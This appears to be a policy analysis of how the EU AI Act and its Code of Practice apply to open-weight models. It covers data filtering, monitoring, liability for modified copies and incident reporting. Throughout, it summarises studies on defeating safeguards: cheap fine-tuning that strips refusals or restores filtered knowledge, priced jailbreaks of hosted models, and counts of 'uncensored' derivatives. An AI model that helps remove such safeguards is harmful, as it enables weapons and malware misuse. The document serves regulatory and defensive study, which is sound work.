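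The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that data to be the real obstacle. The fairly harmless data and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. Filtering therefore protects best against people who have a computer and some skill but no such collection. If someone publishes one, the protection becomes much weaker against everyone.

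Maiwald's team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on models that process protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. The largest became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences, which the team already had, restored the model's general performance on viral sequences for $47 to $79.

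In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge after token filtering as after unlearning.

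*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a step to filtering by regularly interrupting training to push the model away from some of the removed medical documents. At about 1 billion parameters, restoring the model's performance on medical text took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the model's training tokens. On medical exam questions, the method's advantage over token-level filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

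Nobody knows how these results carry over to the largest open-weight models, some of which have about a trillion parameters. The studies disagree on the effect of model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share.

Filtering training data is still the most durable option. Under the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, and a developer that intends to publish a model with dangerous biological potential would struggle to justify skipping a safeguard that uses so little computing. But the developer has to decide to filter before training begins. Meta, for example, can't filter the data behind Llama 3.1 405B before the August 2027 deadline without training a new model.

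### Proving that a safeguard lasts

Appendix 3.3 of the safety chapter requires signatories to test their mitigations, including under fine-tuning attacks. The depth of testing depends on how much the decision to release relies on the mitigation. If a developer argues that its model is acceptable because it filtered virology out of the training data, it has to try seriously to teach the model virology. Signatories must also consider how likely a mitigation is to become less effective. Mitigations in published weights are very likely to do so, since attacks improve, computing gets cheaper and the developer can't repair the copies already in circulation.

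One failed attack is weak evidence that a model resists tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models. In its experiments, rewriting some of a model's internal parameters without changing its answers reversed which of two models took longer to retrain. The slow recovery of filtered models may therefore be due to the arrangement of their parameters as well as the missing knowledge. These experiments cover particular runs with a limited attack budget, so they don't show that filtering fails, but they are a reason for developers to test several kinds of attack before relying on one encouraging result.

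The Model Report must describe each mitigation's limitations and compare the model's risk with mitigations in place to its risk when evaluators elicit its full capabilities. For a well-defended hosted model, the difference is a fair measure of what the safeguards achieve. But if an open-weight model's refusals can be removed for a few hundred dollars, the risk with mitigations in place applies only to casual users, so the release decision should be based on the risk at full capability.

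Comparing hosted and downloaded versions of one model would help show which mitigations remain in the weights, but the versions must differ only in the safeguard being tested. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the developer's servers with its filter and reasoning mode on, and on another company's servers with both off, so any difference in the results could come from either change.

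### A thousand harmful requests

Suppose people send a model 1,000 harmful requests and, without safeguards, it gives useful help every time. On the developer's servers, a filter stops 95% of the requests, so 50 succeed. If the same people download the model and run it without the filter, all 1,000 succeed. A safeguard in the weights would have to stop 950 of them to match the filter.

A companion filter recovers part of the loss. If 600 of the requests go through companies that keep an equally good filter, 30 of those succeed. All of the other 400 also succeed, for a total of 430.

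On the developer's servers, 50 of the 1,000 requests succeed. The published weights run without a filter, so filtering the training data matches that result only if it leaves the model unable to help with 950 of the requests. If the model still helps with one in five, 200 succeed, four times as many.

Suppose that 40 of the requests come from people who have a retrained copy or paste in the missing information, and that they always succeed. The filtered model can match the hosted version only if no more than 10 of the other 960 requests succeed, so the filtering must work about 99% of the time. If more than 50 requests come from such people, no amount of data filtering can match the hosted version.

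The studies above can't supply real values for this sum because they measure exam scores and how well a model predicts text, not the share of harmful requests that succeed. The sum also treats all requests as equally dangerous, although someone who goes to the trouble of retraining a model is probably more determined than the average user.

### Hosted models are jailbroken too

Defenders of open weights can reply that the 95% filter in the example overstates how well hosted models are protected. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI tested four hosted models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). If someone had such a jailbreak, the filter would stop fewer than 250 of their 1,000 requests.

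| Model | Safeguard | Estimated cost of defeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI, hosted) | Developer's full set | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, hosted) | Developer's full set | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), both hosted | Developer's full set | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | Refusal training | under $500 |
| *Deep Ignorance* models (open-weight) | Data filtering | under $100, plus suitable data |

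The rows aren't fully comparable. The hosted figures are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools to search for a working prompt, and FAR.AI warns that an expert would find more ways to bypass the safeguards. The open-weight figures include the cost of computing but not of skilled labour. Still, the reply is right about some hosted models, because Grok's safeguards were cheaper to defeat than Kimi's.

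Hosting still seems to make a difference. The two strongest hosted models withstood attacks that cost many times more than any measured for breaking an open-weight safeguard. FAR.AI also found that every weakness in the other two hosted models involved a known class of attack for which defences already exist. Their developers can therefore fix these weaknesses for all users at once, which a publisher of weights can't do.

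Once someone has stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model, they can share the modified model, and others can use it without repeating the work. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models in circulation have had their safeguards deliberately disabled. People can also share jailbreak prompts, but the developer of a hosted model can block a prompt after learning of it.

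Measure 5.1 requires a signatory's mitigations to be sufficiently robust, even if a competitor's are weaker. xAI signed the safety chapter, so this requirement also covers any systemic-risk model it hosts. A $58 jailbreak of Grok is therefore a reason to question xAI's compliance, but it does not justify expecting less of developers that publish weights.

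## Who answers for modified copies

A copy of an open-weight model that has been stripped of its safeguards is one kind of derivative, a model made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise changing published weights. Whoever makes a derivative is a downstream modifier. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the AI Act has no rule on who is responsible for a modified model. The Commission tried to fill this gap in July 2025.

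### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as its indicator, so a modifier is likely to count as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

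Modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

A modifier whose changes to a systemic-risk model meet the criterion must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The original provider keeps its own duties, so both may have to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission accepted that few modifications would meet the criterion at first but expected more to do so as modifiers used more compute.

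The rule covers only modifications by someone other than the original developer. If the developer fine-tunes its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model. Who counts as having made a change also depends partly on who controls the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's interface, the developer still holds the weights, so the change may count as the developer's own.

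### A small fine-tune of a large model

A developer might use 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them in use for every token. Someone who modifies that model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning this model takes 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token.

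| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune to remove refusals | 10 million | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.0002% |
| Fine-tune as long as the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models | 305 million | 7.3 × 10^20 | 0.007% |
| Smallest fine-tune that reaches the line | 4.2 trillion | 10^25 | 100% |

Ten million tokens is a generous allowance for removing refusals, since 64 examples were enough for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Even so, the threshold is more than 400,000 times the compute needed to fine-tune on that many tokens. If the modifier didn't know the original model's training compute, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still about 140,000 times the compute of the fine-tune.

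Under the compute criterion, someone who removes a model's refusals isn't a provider and has no duty to assess the modified model, mitigate its risks or report incidents. Someone who spent millions training the model on medicine, without changing its refusals, would have those duties.

The Commission could try to close this gap without changing the law. Compute is only an indication of whether a modifier becomes a provider, and the test itself includes a significant change in systemic risk. Removing a dangerous model's safeguards could well cause such a change. But in its FAQ, the Commission assures modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies as modifications above the one-third compute threshold. A fine-tuner who relied on that assurance would have a good defence. The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on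 what the law means.

Measuring by compute also gives odd results for other kinds of derivative. Merging two models can take little computing, but the guidelines' annex counts the compute used to train the original models towards the training compute of the merged model. On one reading, a hobbyist who averages two large models on a rented server becomes a provider of a systemic-risk model. There is also no rule for adding up changes by different people. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original compute, they use three quarters in total, but none of them crosses the threshold measured against the original model.

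The Act treats AI systems, the finished products built on models, differently from the models themselves. Someone whose changes make a system high-risk may become its new provider, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. That rule depends on what the modified system is for, so even a cheap change can trigger it.

### Whether the original developer answers

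The original developer does not necessarily become the provider of every small derivative. A provider develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. That definition fits the original developer poorly when someone else has stripped the safeguards from a copy, so the copy may have no provider.

The original developer remains the provider of the original model, and Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate risks from that model's release and use. Under the one-third rule, the Commission makes those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such extensive changes will alter the systemic risk. That suggests the original provider should foresee smaller changes, although the Commission doesn't draw this conclusion. Removing a model's refusals is cheap, common and well documented, so a developer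 could hardly claim not to have foreseen it.

The Code supports this view. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety chapter's glossary, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions and the same versions with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". A copy of a developer's best model with its safeguards removed closely matches that wording.

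For risk assessment, it seems better to read the glossary as covering versions made by others as well as the signatory's own. The definition isn't limited to versions that the signatory makes, and the glossary defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors". Signatories also agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose. The narrower reading, which covers only the signatory's own versions, has some support, since many developers keep an internal version that refuses nothing, and the Code elsewhere requires signatories to give evaluators access to the version with the fewest mitigations. The broader reading would be less convincing for duties that assume the signatory controls the copy.

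In practice, this makes the original developer responsible for its decision to publish. If someone misuses a copy of the model in the example above with the refusals removed, the Commission could ask whether the developer had tested the model without its refusals and had good reason to find that risk acceptable. If so, the developer may have met its duty to assess the risk even though the harm occurred. If the developer had tested only the version with refusals, it had already failed in that duty before anyone modified the model.

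Responsibility is harder to assign when a small modification adds something new. A biology company might fine-tune a model on 300 million tokens of unpublished laboratory data and then release the modified model. The company would stay far below the compute threshold, and the original developer may have had no way to know what the model would learn from the data. This leaves a gap in responsibility. The developer's duty to anticipate retraining narrows the gap, but only for attackers and data it could reasonably have considered.

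A recital in the safety chapter recognises the importance of cooperating with licensees and downstream modifiers, and mentions agreements to share information about risk. Under such an agreement, the biology company might tell the developer what it had changed and what its own tests had found. But the recital doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed the Code, and the anonymous modifier who strips out refusals has no wish to cooperate. The developer must first find the modified copy, which requires monitoring, and it may learn of harm only if someone reports the incident.

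None of this settles who compensates a victim. The guidelines interpret only the AI Act and don't apply to EU liability law.

### What a licence can do

A developer can write some of the missing duties into its licence. The licence could forbid users to remove safeguards, require companies to keep a companion filter running, or require modifiers to document their changes and pass on the same terms. If a named company breaks these terms, the developer can withdraw permission or sue, and it can ask a platform to take down a derivative that violates them.

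These terms work best on businesses with assets and a reputation. A prohibition doesn't physically stop anyone, as the alleged military use of Meta's models showed. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and find a court with jurisdiction over them. This is harder with derivatives because, as Casper and colleagues note, open-weight models are often modified in many stages across several countries, and each stage adds another person who may have changed something.

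An ordinary open-source model can lose its exemption from the documentation duties if its licence terms are too strict. The Commission's guidelines accept proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but a ban on removing safeguards restricts modification and so might disqualify the licence. Systemic-risk models do not get this exemption, so their providers have no reason under the Act to avoid strict terms, though they may worry about putting customers off.

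### Licences that leave out the EU

A developer might instead try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of the EU. Suppose it first supplies the model outside the EU, and another company then builds the model into a product sold in the EU. Under the guidelines, the original developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU market, the company selling the product becomes the provider.

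The result is strange compared with the one-third rule. A small European software company that uses an excluded systemic-risk model without changing any parameters could take on every Article 55 duty, including assessing a model whose training data it has never seen. Under the one-third rule, someone who strips out the same model's safeguards and shares the files might have none of those duties.

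The exact wording of a licence matters. Meta's April 2025 terms for Llama 4 withhold the licence for multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta published are multimodal. But the terms let people in the EU use products that contain the models, so an American company could build a chatbot on Llama 4 and offer it to Europeans.

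Meta's clause probably doesn't clearly exclude the EU market. It kept the weights from European developers but allowed products built elsewhere into the market, and under the Commission's test Meta would probably still be the provider of the model inside those products. The two models were probably trained with less than 10^25 operations, so Article 55 may not apply to them. The same clause on a larger model would give its developer little protection from the Article 55 duties.

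A stricter clause might still fail if people in the EU could download the files, because the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository for direct download in the EU as one example of placing it on the market. A developer that wanted its exclusion to hold would also need, at least, to block downloads from the EU.

Even a licence that successfully excludes European users mainly changes who is responsible. Law-abiding European companies and researchers lose access to the model, while an attacker can download a copy from another site. A cyberattack on a European hospital would be just as harmful if the attacker used the model in a country where the licence was valid.

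### Sharing duties with hosts and deployers

Several other parties hold some of the control the publisher gave up. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face distribute the files. Inference providers run models on their own servers for paying customers. Deployers, such as a bank with a chatbot, use AI systems in their work.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that modifiers can make rules for the original developer ineffective by improving a model's capabilities or weakening its safety features. One answer is to impose duties directly on modifiers. The argument extends to the companies that distribute and run modified models.

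It is strongest for inference providers, since they can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. Users also have more reason to turn to these providers for large models, because few people own the hardware to run them. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB, so just holding it in memory takes seven 80 GB graphics processors. People can rent the hardware, but then the company renting it out may know who they are.

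Hosting platforms have less control, because they can't see what happens after a download. They can still remove a derivative, restrict access to it or label it. At present, a platform doesn't become a model's provider just because someone else uploads the model to it. A duty to act on specific complaints would be much lighter than a duty to test every upload for weapons knowledge, and most platforms couldn't do that testing competently.

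The EU has already placed duties on these later stages for one kind of harm. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban covers companies that market such systems for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures, and deployers who use them to make such material. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. This approach suits derivatives well because it applies however much compute a modification used. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

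One argument against placing duties directly on downstream developers is that, as Williams and colleagues point out, they are numerous and diverse, which makes such duties hard to design. The safety chapter's drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind, but thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. If everyone who modified a model had to write a Framework and commission outside evaluations, careful small companies would stop publishing their models, while individuals who took less care would ignore the rule.

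Stripped models also have legitimate uses. Researchers need them to measure what a model can do, and a platform that feared liability might delete their work along with everything else. Strict duties on European hosts could push the worst derivatives to foreign sites or file-sharing networks, where nobody responds to complaints. Filtering by inference providers also has a drawback, since some companies choose open-weight models so that nobody reads their prompts.

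Shared responsibility could also give the original developer an excuse to take less care before publishing, because it could point to thousands of hosts and deployers with duties of their own. Yet the developer knows most about the model and makes the one decision that nobody can reverse, which is to publish the weights.

The better division gives later parties narrow duties that match what they control. An inference provider that offers a systemic-risk model could be required to run an adequate filter and report serious incidents. A platform could be required to act on well-founded complaints, with an exception for research. A modifier who knowingly publishes a version without safeguards could face a specific duty, such as restricting access to it, instead of all of Article 55. The original developer would still have to assess what happens when people ignore all of these rules, because some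 of those people will run the model at home.

The Code can't create these duties, because it is voluntary. The Commission could revise its guidelines to treat the deliberate removal of safeguards as a significant change in systemic risk, but that would make the modifier a full provider. A narrower duty, or any duty for platforms and inference providers that don't count as providers of the model, would need new legislation.

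## Monitoring a model that runs on other people's machines

A developer often learns of a modified copy of its model only if it looks for one. Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to carry out post-market monitoring. They must gather information about a model from the day it goes on the EU market until it is retired.

### What Measure 3.5 requires

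Signatories monitor a model mainly to find out whether a systemic risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Reasons for an update include new tools that extend what the model can do, new ways of using it, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on earlier results. Signatories must also use "best efforts" to gather information for their Frameworks' forecasts of when their models will reach a higher risk tier.

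Monitoring must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It has to do three things:

- gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running code) and effects;
- take into account eleven example methods;
- cover any AI systems that the signatory itself offers or runs on the model.

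Taking a method into account does not require using it, so a signatory can leave one out for a good reason. The methods differ in what the developer needs in order to use them.

| What the developer needs | Example methods in Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Contact with users and the public | User feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident reporting forms; bug bounties; community evaluations and leaderboards; talks with affected groups; watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media; support for outside research; collecting information about breaches of use restrictions |
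| Control of the running model | Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs |
| Weights that are not public | Monitoring what third parties can't see, such as hidden reasoning |

A developer that publishes weights can use nine of the eleven methods, but that count overstates how well it can monitor its model, because those nine mostly pick up what people choose to report or post. They don't include logging, which also picks up what people would rather hide.

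The Code mentions watermarks as an aid to logging, and in principle they could work without a server. A developer could build a statistical signature into the text its model generates and then search for it online. According to Casper and colleagues, some watermarks depend on special text-generation software that users can switch off. Others are built into the weights, but common changes such as compression, fine-tuning and merging can make them undetectable.

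A related technique uses a model's weights to infer which older model it was derived from. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and current methods can't handle merged models well. Casper and colleagues searched the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models and found no mention of either technique, though the developers may have used such techniques without reporting it.

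### What hosted customers reveal about private users

Mistral AI publishes model weights and also sells access to models on its own servers. If its chatbot runs on a systemic-risk model, Mistral must monitor the model's use in the chatbot, even if anyone can also download the model. The Code's wording covers AI systems, so it might not cover an API that only connects other companies' software to the model. But a signatory that had logs from such an API and ignored them would struggle to show that its monitoring was appropriate.

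Logs from the hosted version are good evidence of faults in the model itself. If that version tends to manipulate vulnerable users, unaltered downloads probably do too. The logs are much weaker evidence of who runs the weights privately and why.

Hosted and private users favour different models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models, including their traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models. Meta's share of that traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Yet Meta's Llama was the most common model family in *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company. SentinelLABS scanned for computers that run Ollama, a program for using models locally, and that accept connections from the internet.

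The comparison is rough because the OpenRouter figures are monthly, while the scan ran for 293 days. The OpenRouter figures also cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list. Model size probably explains much of the difference. The machines in the scan most often ran models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which fit on ordinary hardware. Systemic-risk models are usually far larger, and few people can run them at home, so people who use hosted versions may be more typical of all users of those models.

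People who use a hosted model are unlikely to be typical of misusers, because someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to avoid a server that keeps logs. Suppose Mistral found 20 attempts at serious misuse in a million hosted conversations. It could not tell from those logs whether the rate among private copies was much higher, because misusers prefer them, or lower, because most private copies might be doing routine work such as processing invoices.

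The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly recommends inferring the likely abuse of downloaded models from abuse of comparable hosted ones. It says such indirect methods "do not close the visibility gap" but should reveal kinds of misuse for developers to look for. That seems right, since logs from hosted models can show that people have started using models to write a new type of malware, but not how many do so on their own machines.

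### Access for outside evaluators

To help with monitoring, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, including its chains of thought (the reasoning some models write out before they answer). Signatories must publish criteria for choosing the evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. They can normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by no more than 30 business days.

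Publishing the weights is one way the Code allows developers to give outside researchers access to a model, and in some respects it goes further than the Code requires. Researchers whom the developer would never have selected can test the model without the developer watching. This makes monitoring harder, because the developer learns only what those researchers publish or send to it.

Testing a very large model costs money even if the download is free, because running it takes several graphics processors. The Code requires "adequate free access", so the publisher of such a model may have to lend evaluators hardware or let them use a hosted copy without charge.

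The duty to give evaluators access extends to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version that refuses nothing, if one exists. Publishing the ordinary weights doesn't give evaluators that version. A signatory that made one of a systemic-risk model, as OpenAI did of gpt-oss, would have to let evaluators use it. It would preferably do this on its own premises or through a restricted interface, because publishing that version would make it available to everyone.

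Evaluators could themselves modify the public weights, at little cost, so that the model no longer refuses requests. This is a useful fallback, but their version may be less capable than the developer's, so testing it may understate the risk. Results would also be harder to compare if two teams each made their own version.

Licence terms can be another obstacle. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and use legal terms or technical barriers to hinder tests of their safeguards. A signatory couldn't enforce such terms against independent evaluators who meet the Code's conditions.

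### Counting downloads and derivatives

Much of the information about published models is freely available. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, describes the platform's record for each one, which includes its creation date, number of downloads and tags. For a derivative, one tag identifies the model it was made from. A developer can therefore use a simple program to track the visible part of its model's spread.

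Download counts are the easiest figures to get, but they are among the hardest to interpret. Lambert and Brand put cumulative downloads of the models they track at 2.04 billion by March 2026, although elsewhere in their report they give a total of over 3 billion. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, and its figures exclude downloads from other platforms. Automated software tests can therefore add thousands of downloads without any new users, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one.

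Counts of derivatives depend on what uploaders disclose. Lambert and Brand find derivatives through the tag that names a model's parent and count only those whose parent is on their list, so they miss untagged models and many derivatives of derivatives. They also leave out copies that were only converted to run on home computers. Missing derivatives of derivatives matters because *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

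For systemic risk, the most relevant derivatives are those whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for them using 55 terms in several languages and reviewed everything published by 15 known producers. A language model then sorted the 17,727 results. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, this left 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies, plus some merged models and harmful datasets. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a new tool automated the removal of safeguards in late 2025.

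The search finds stripped models that are labeled as such. It would miss one with an innocuous name or one that people share privately. It also counts repositories (a model's pages on the platform), and several may hold the same weights.

Comparison with an earlier study suggests how uncertain the count is. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 stripped models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with data up to March 2025. 10a Labs' search covered almost another year, during which production accelerated, yet its total of 12,360 repositories is only about 760 higher. The earlier study's data began in 2023, but that probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. Either one search missed many models or the two used different criteria for what counts as stripped.

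A developer can't leave monitoring to the platform. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models stripped of their safeguards under its content policy. The stripped models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total, though download counts are an imperfect measure of use.

### Looking for use

Software built on the models gives some indication of how people use them, which counts of files don't. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend stripped models. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. This is evidence of intended use, but it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed.

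The Code also suggests collecting information about breaches of use restrictions. The first problem is that the restrictions get lost. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by switching to a permissive licence. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype tool for detecting licence conflicts, and a signatory could run something similar, but it would detect missing clauses rather than misuse. The main effect of a missing clause is that later users may never learn what the original developer prohibited.

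The SentinelLABS scan comes closest to showing models in use. It found 175,108 machines in 130 countries. About 48% advertised that their models could use tools, which can include running code or contacting other software. At least 201 had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. The tool figure is the kind of information sought under Measure 3.5, because access to tools is one of the affordances that can make a Model Report out of date.

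The scan misses a lot. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer, so the scan doesn't detect users who keep that setting. On exposed machines, it identified models and settings but not conversations. SentinelLABS also couldn't determine the network type of 16% to 19% of those machines, depending on the classification method, which makes it harder to find whoever is responsible for them.

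These studies also describe mostly small models. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with under 10 billion parameters, most of which fall well below the systemic-risk threshold. The spread of these models shows how copying works, but not how many people are running stripped copies of the largest models, which a signatory would most like to know.

### What hosted developers cannot see

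Logs have gaps as well. Some business customers of hosted models have agreements that the developer won't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Others reach the model through a cloud company, which may hold the records instead. A developer that has promised not to keep data can't check months later whether anyone used a newly discovered jailbreak.

Even complete logs don't record the consequences of a conversation. If a user asks for help with a chemistry protocol, the developer sees the question and the answer, but not whether the user is a student or what happens in the laboratory. Measure 3.5 calls for information about a model's effects, and a developer that hosts its model also relies on news reports, researchers and complaints to learn about them.

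The difference between monitoring hosted and open-weight models is therefore smaller than it first appears, but a difference remains. A hosted developer that keeps no records can still run an automatic filter on each request before discarding it, and it usually knows which customer sent the request. It agreed by contract not to keep records, and it could renegotiate that contract. A publisher of weights never receives the requests and can't arrange to receive them later.

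### When monitoring ends

Under the glossary, post-market monitoring lasts until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". This end point suits hosted models, because switching off the servers also ends their use. If a developer deletes an open-weight model's files, it stops distributing the model itself, but others can keep using and sharing the copies they have already downloaded.

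10a Labs found that other people repackaged each stripped model 2.4 times on average, under separate accounts and often on separate platforms, so removing one page left the model available elsewhere. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. This shows that a removal can take out many copies at once, but also that a developer can't count on any one copy staying in the same place.

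The glossary could mean that a model is retired when its developer stops offering it, which would end the developer's monitoring duty. This fits the ordinary meaning of "retirement". It could also mean that the model remains available on the market for as long as anyone supplies it there. The AI Act gives this second reading some support, since it defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not for payment, and doesn't limit this to the original provider. On that reading, the developer's duty would continue while a cloud company still sold access to the model, but might not if only a hobbyist's mirror still offered it.

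On the first reading, under which withdrawal ends monitoring, a developer that discovered its published model was dangerous could delete the files and stop monitoring when it had most reason to continue. The Code requires every measure to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which favours continued monitoring, at least after a withdrawal for safety reasons.

Monitoring a model until the last copy disappears would be unreasonable too, since some copies may last indefinitely. Under the Code's principle of proportionality, a developer could scale back its monitoring as stronger models replace the old one, keeping only a working address for reports and an occasional search for dangerous derivatives. A duty that continues after a model is no longer sold would fit the Code, which already requires signatories to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release.

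### Whether effort is enough

A publisher of weights can argue that it meets Measure 3.5 by making a serious effort with the methods available to it. The eleven methods listed in the measure are only examples, and most of them work without access to users' prompts. The drafters clearly had open weights in mind, because the measure mentions public parameters twice, once as a way to give evaluators access. It would be odd for them to approve of publication in a measure that no publisher of weights could comply with.

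The opposing argument is that "best efforts" applies only to information for the forecasts, while the main duty is to conduct appropriate monitoring, meaning monitoring that suits its purpose. If that purpose is to find out whether a risk has become unacceptable, and the developer can't see the misuse that would make it so, then its monitoring isn't appropriate, however much work it involves.

Both arguments have some force, but the second assumes that a developer must see how a model is used in order to judge its risk. Whether this is true depends on why the developer considered the risk acceptable. Monitoring is suitable if it can detect the conditions, set out in the Model Report, under which the justification for release would no longer hold.

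A developer might publish a model because its tests showed that even a retrained copy gives no serious help with biological weapons. That justification would fail if someone found a way to get such help from the model. Outside researchers might well discover one, and the developer can also test popular derivatives for this capability. This monitoring can check the developer's reasoning without access to private conversations, although a group could still find a method and keep it secret.

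Another developer might publish a model that is dangerous once someone removes its safeguards, arguing that few people will bother to misuse it. That argument would fail if misuse became common, and the developer has no reliable way to detect this. Bug bounties would not fix the problem. The developer would have to either justify the release differently or keep the model on its own servers.

Even where effort can be enough to comply, it has to be substantial. 10a Labs mapped thousands of stripped models without privileged access, so a large signatory can hardly claim that it lacks the resources to do the same. It does not have to test every derivative, which Casper and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem at the scale of thousands of models. Under the glossary, references to a model generally include versions that "are used widely", so it makes sense to start with the most popular derivatives.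 Because a few accounts make most of the copies, regular checks on those accounts would cover much of the visible supply. A signatory that published a systemic-risk model and offered only a feedback form would fail Measure 3.5 on either argument.

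## Reporting serious incidents without access to the inputs

Commitment 9 of the safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires signatories to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. A recital adds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following harms, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists:

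- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code also sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which isn't on this list. Its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a signatory could argue that it only has to report breaches that cause one of the listed harms. The theft of a million people's personal data might qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights, but it's less clear whether the theft of one company's chip designs would qualify as a listed harm. The Code names cyberattacks, so the safer course is to report both.

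A developer's duty to report serious incidents extends to other people's use of its model. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act applies the duty where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", without limiting whose use. A developer can also file a report without controlling the copy involved. It therefore makes sense to treat an incident involving a slightly modified version as one involving the original model, since the modifier will seldom be a provider with its own duties.

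### Finding incidents from outside

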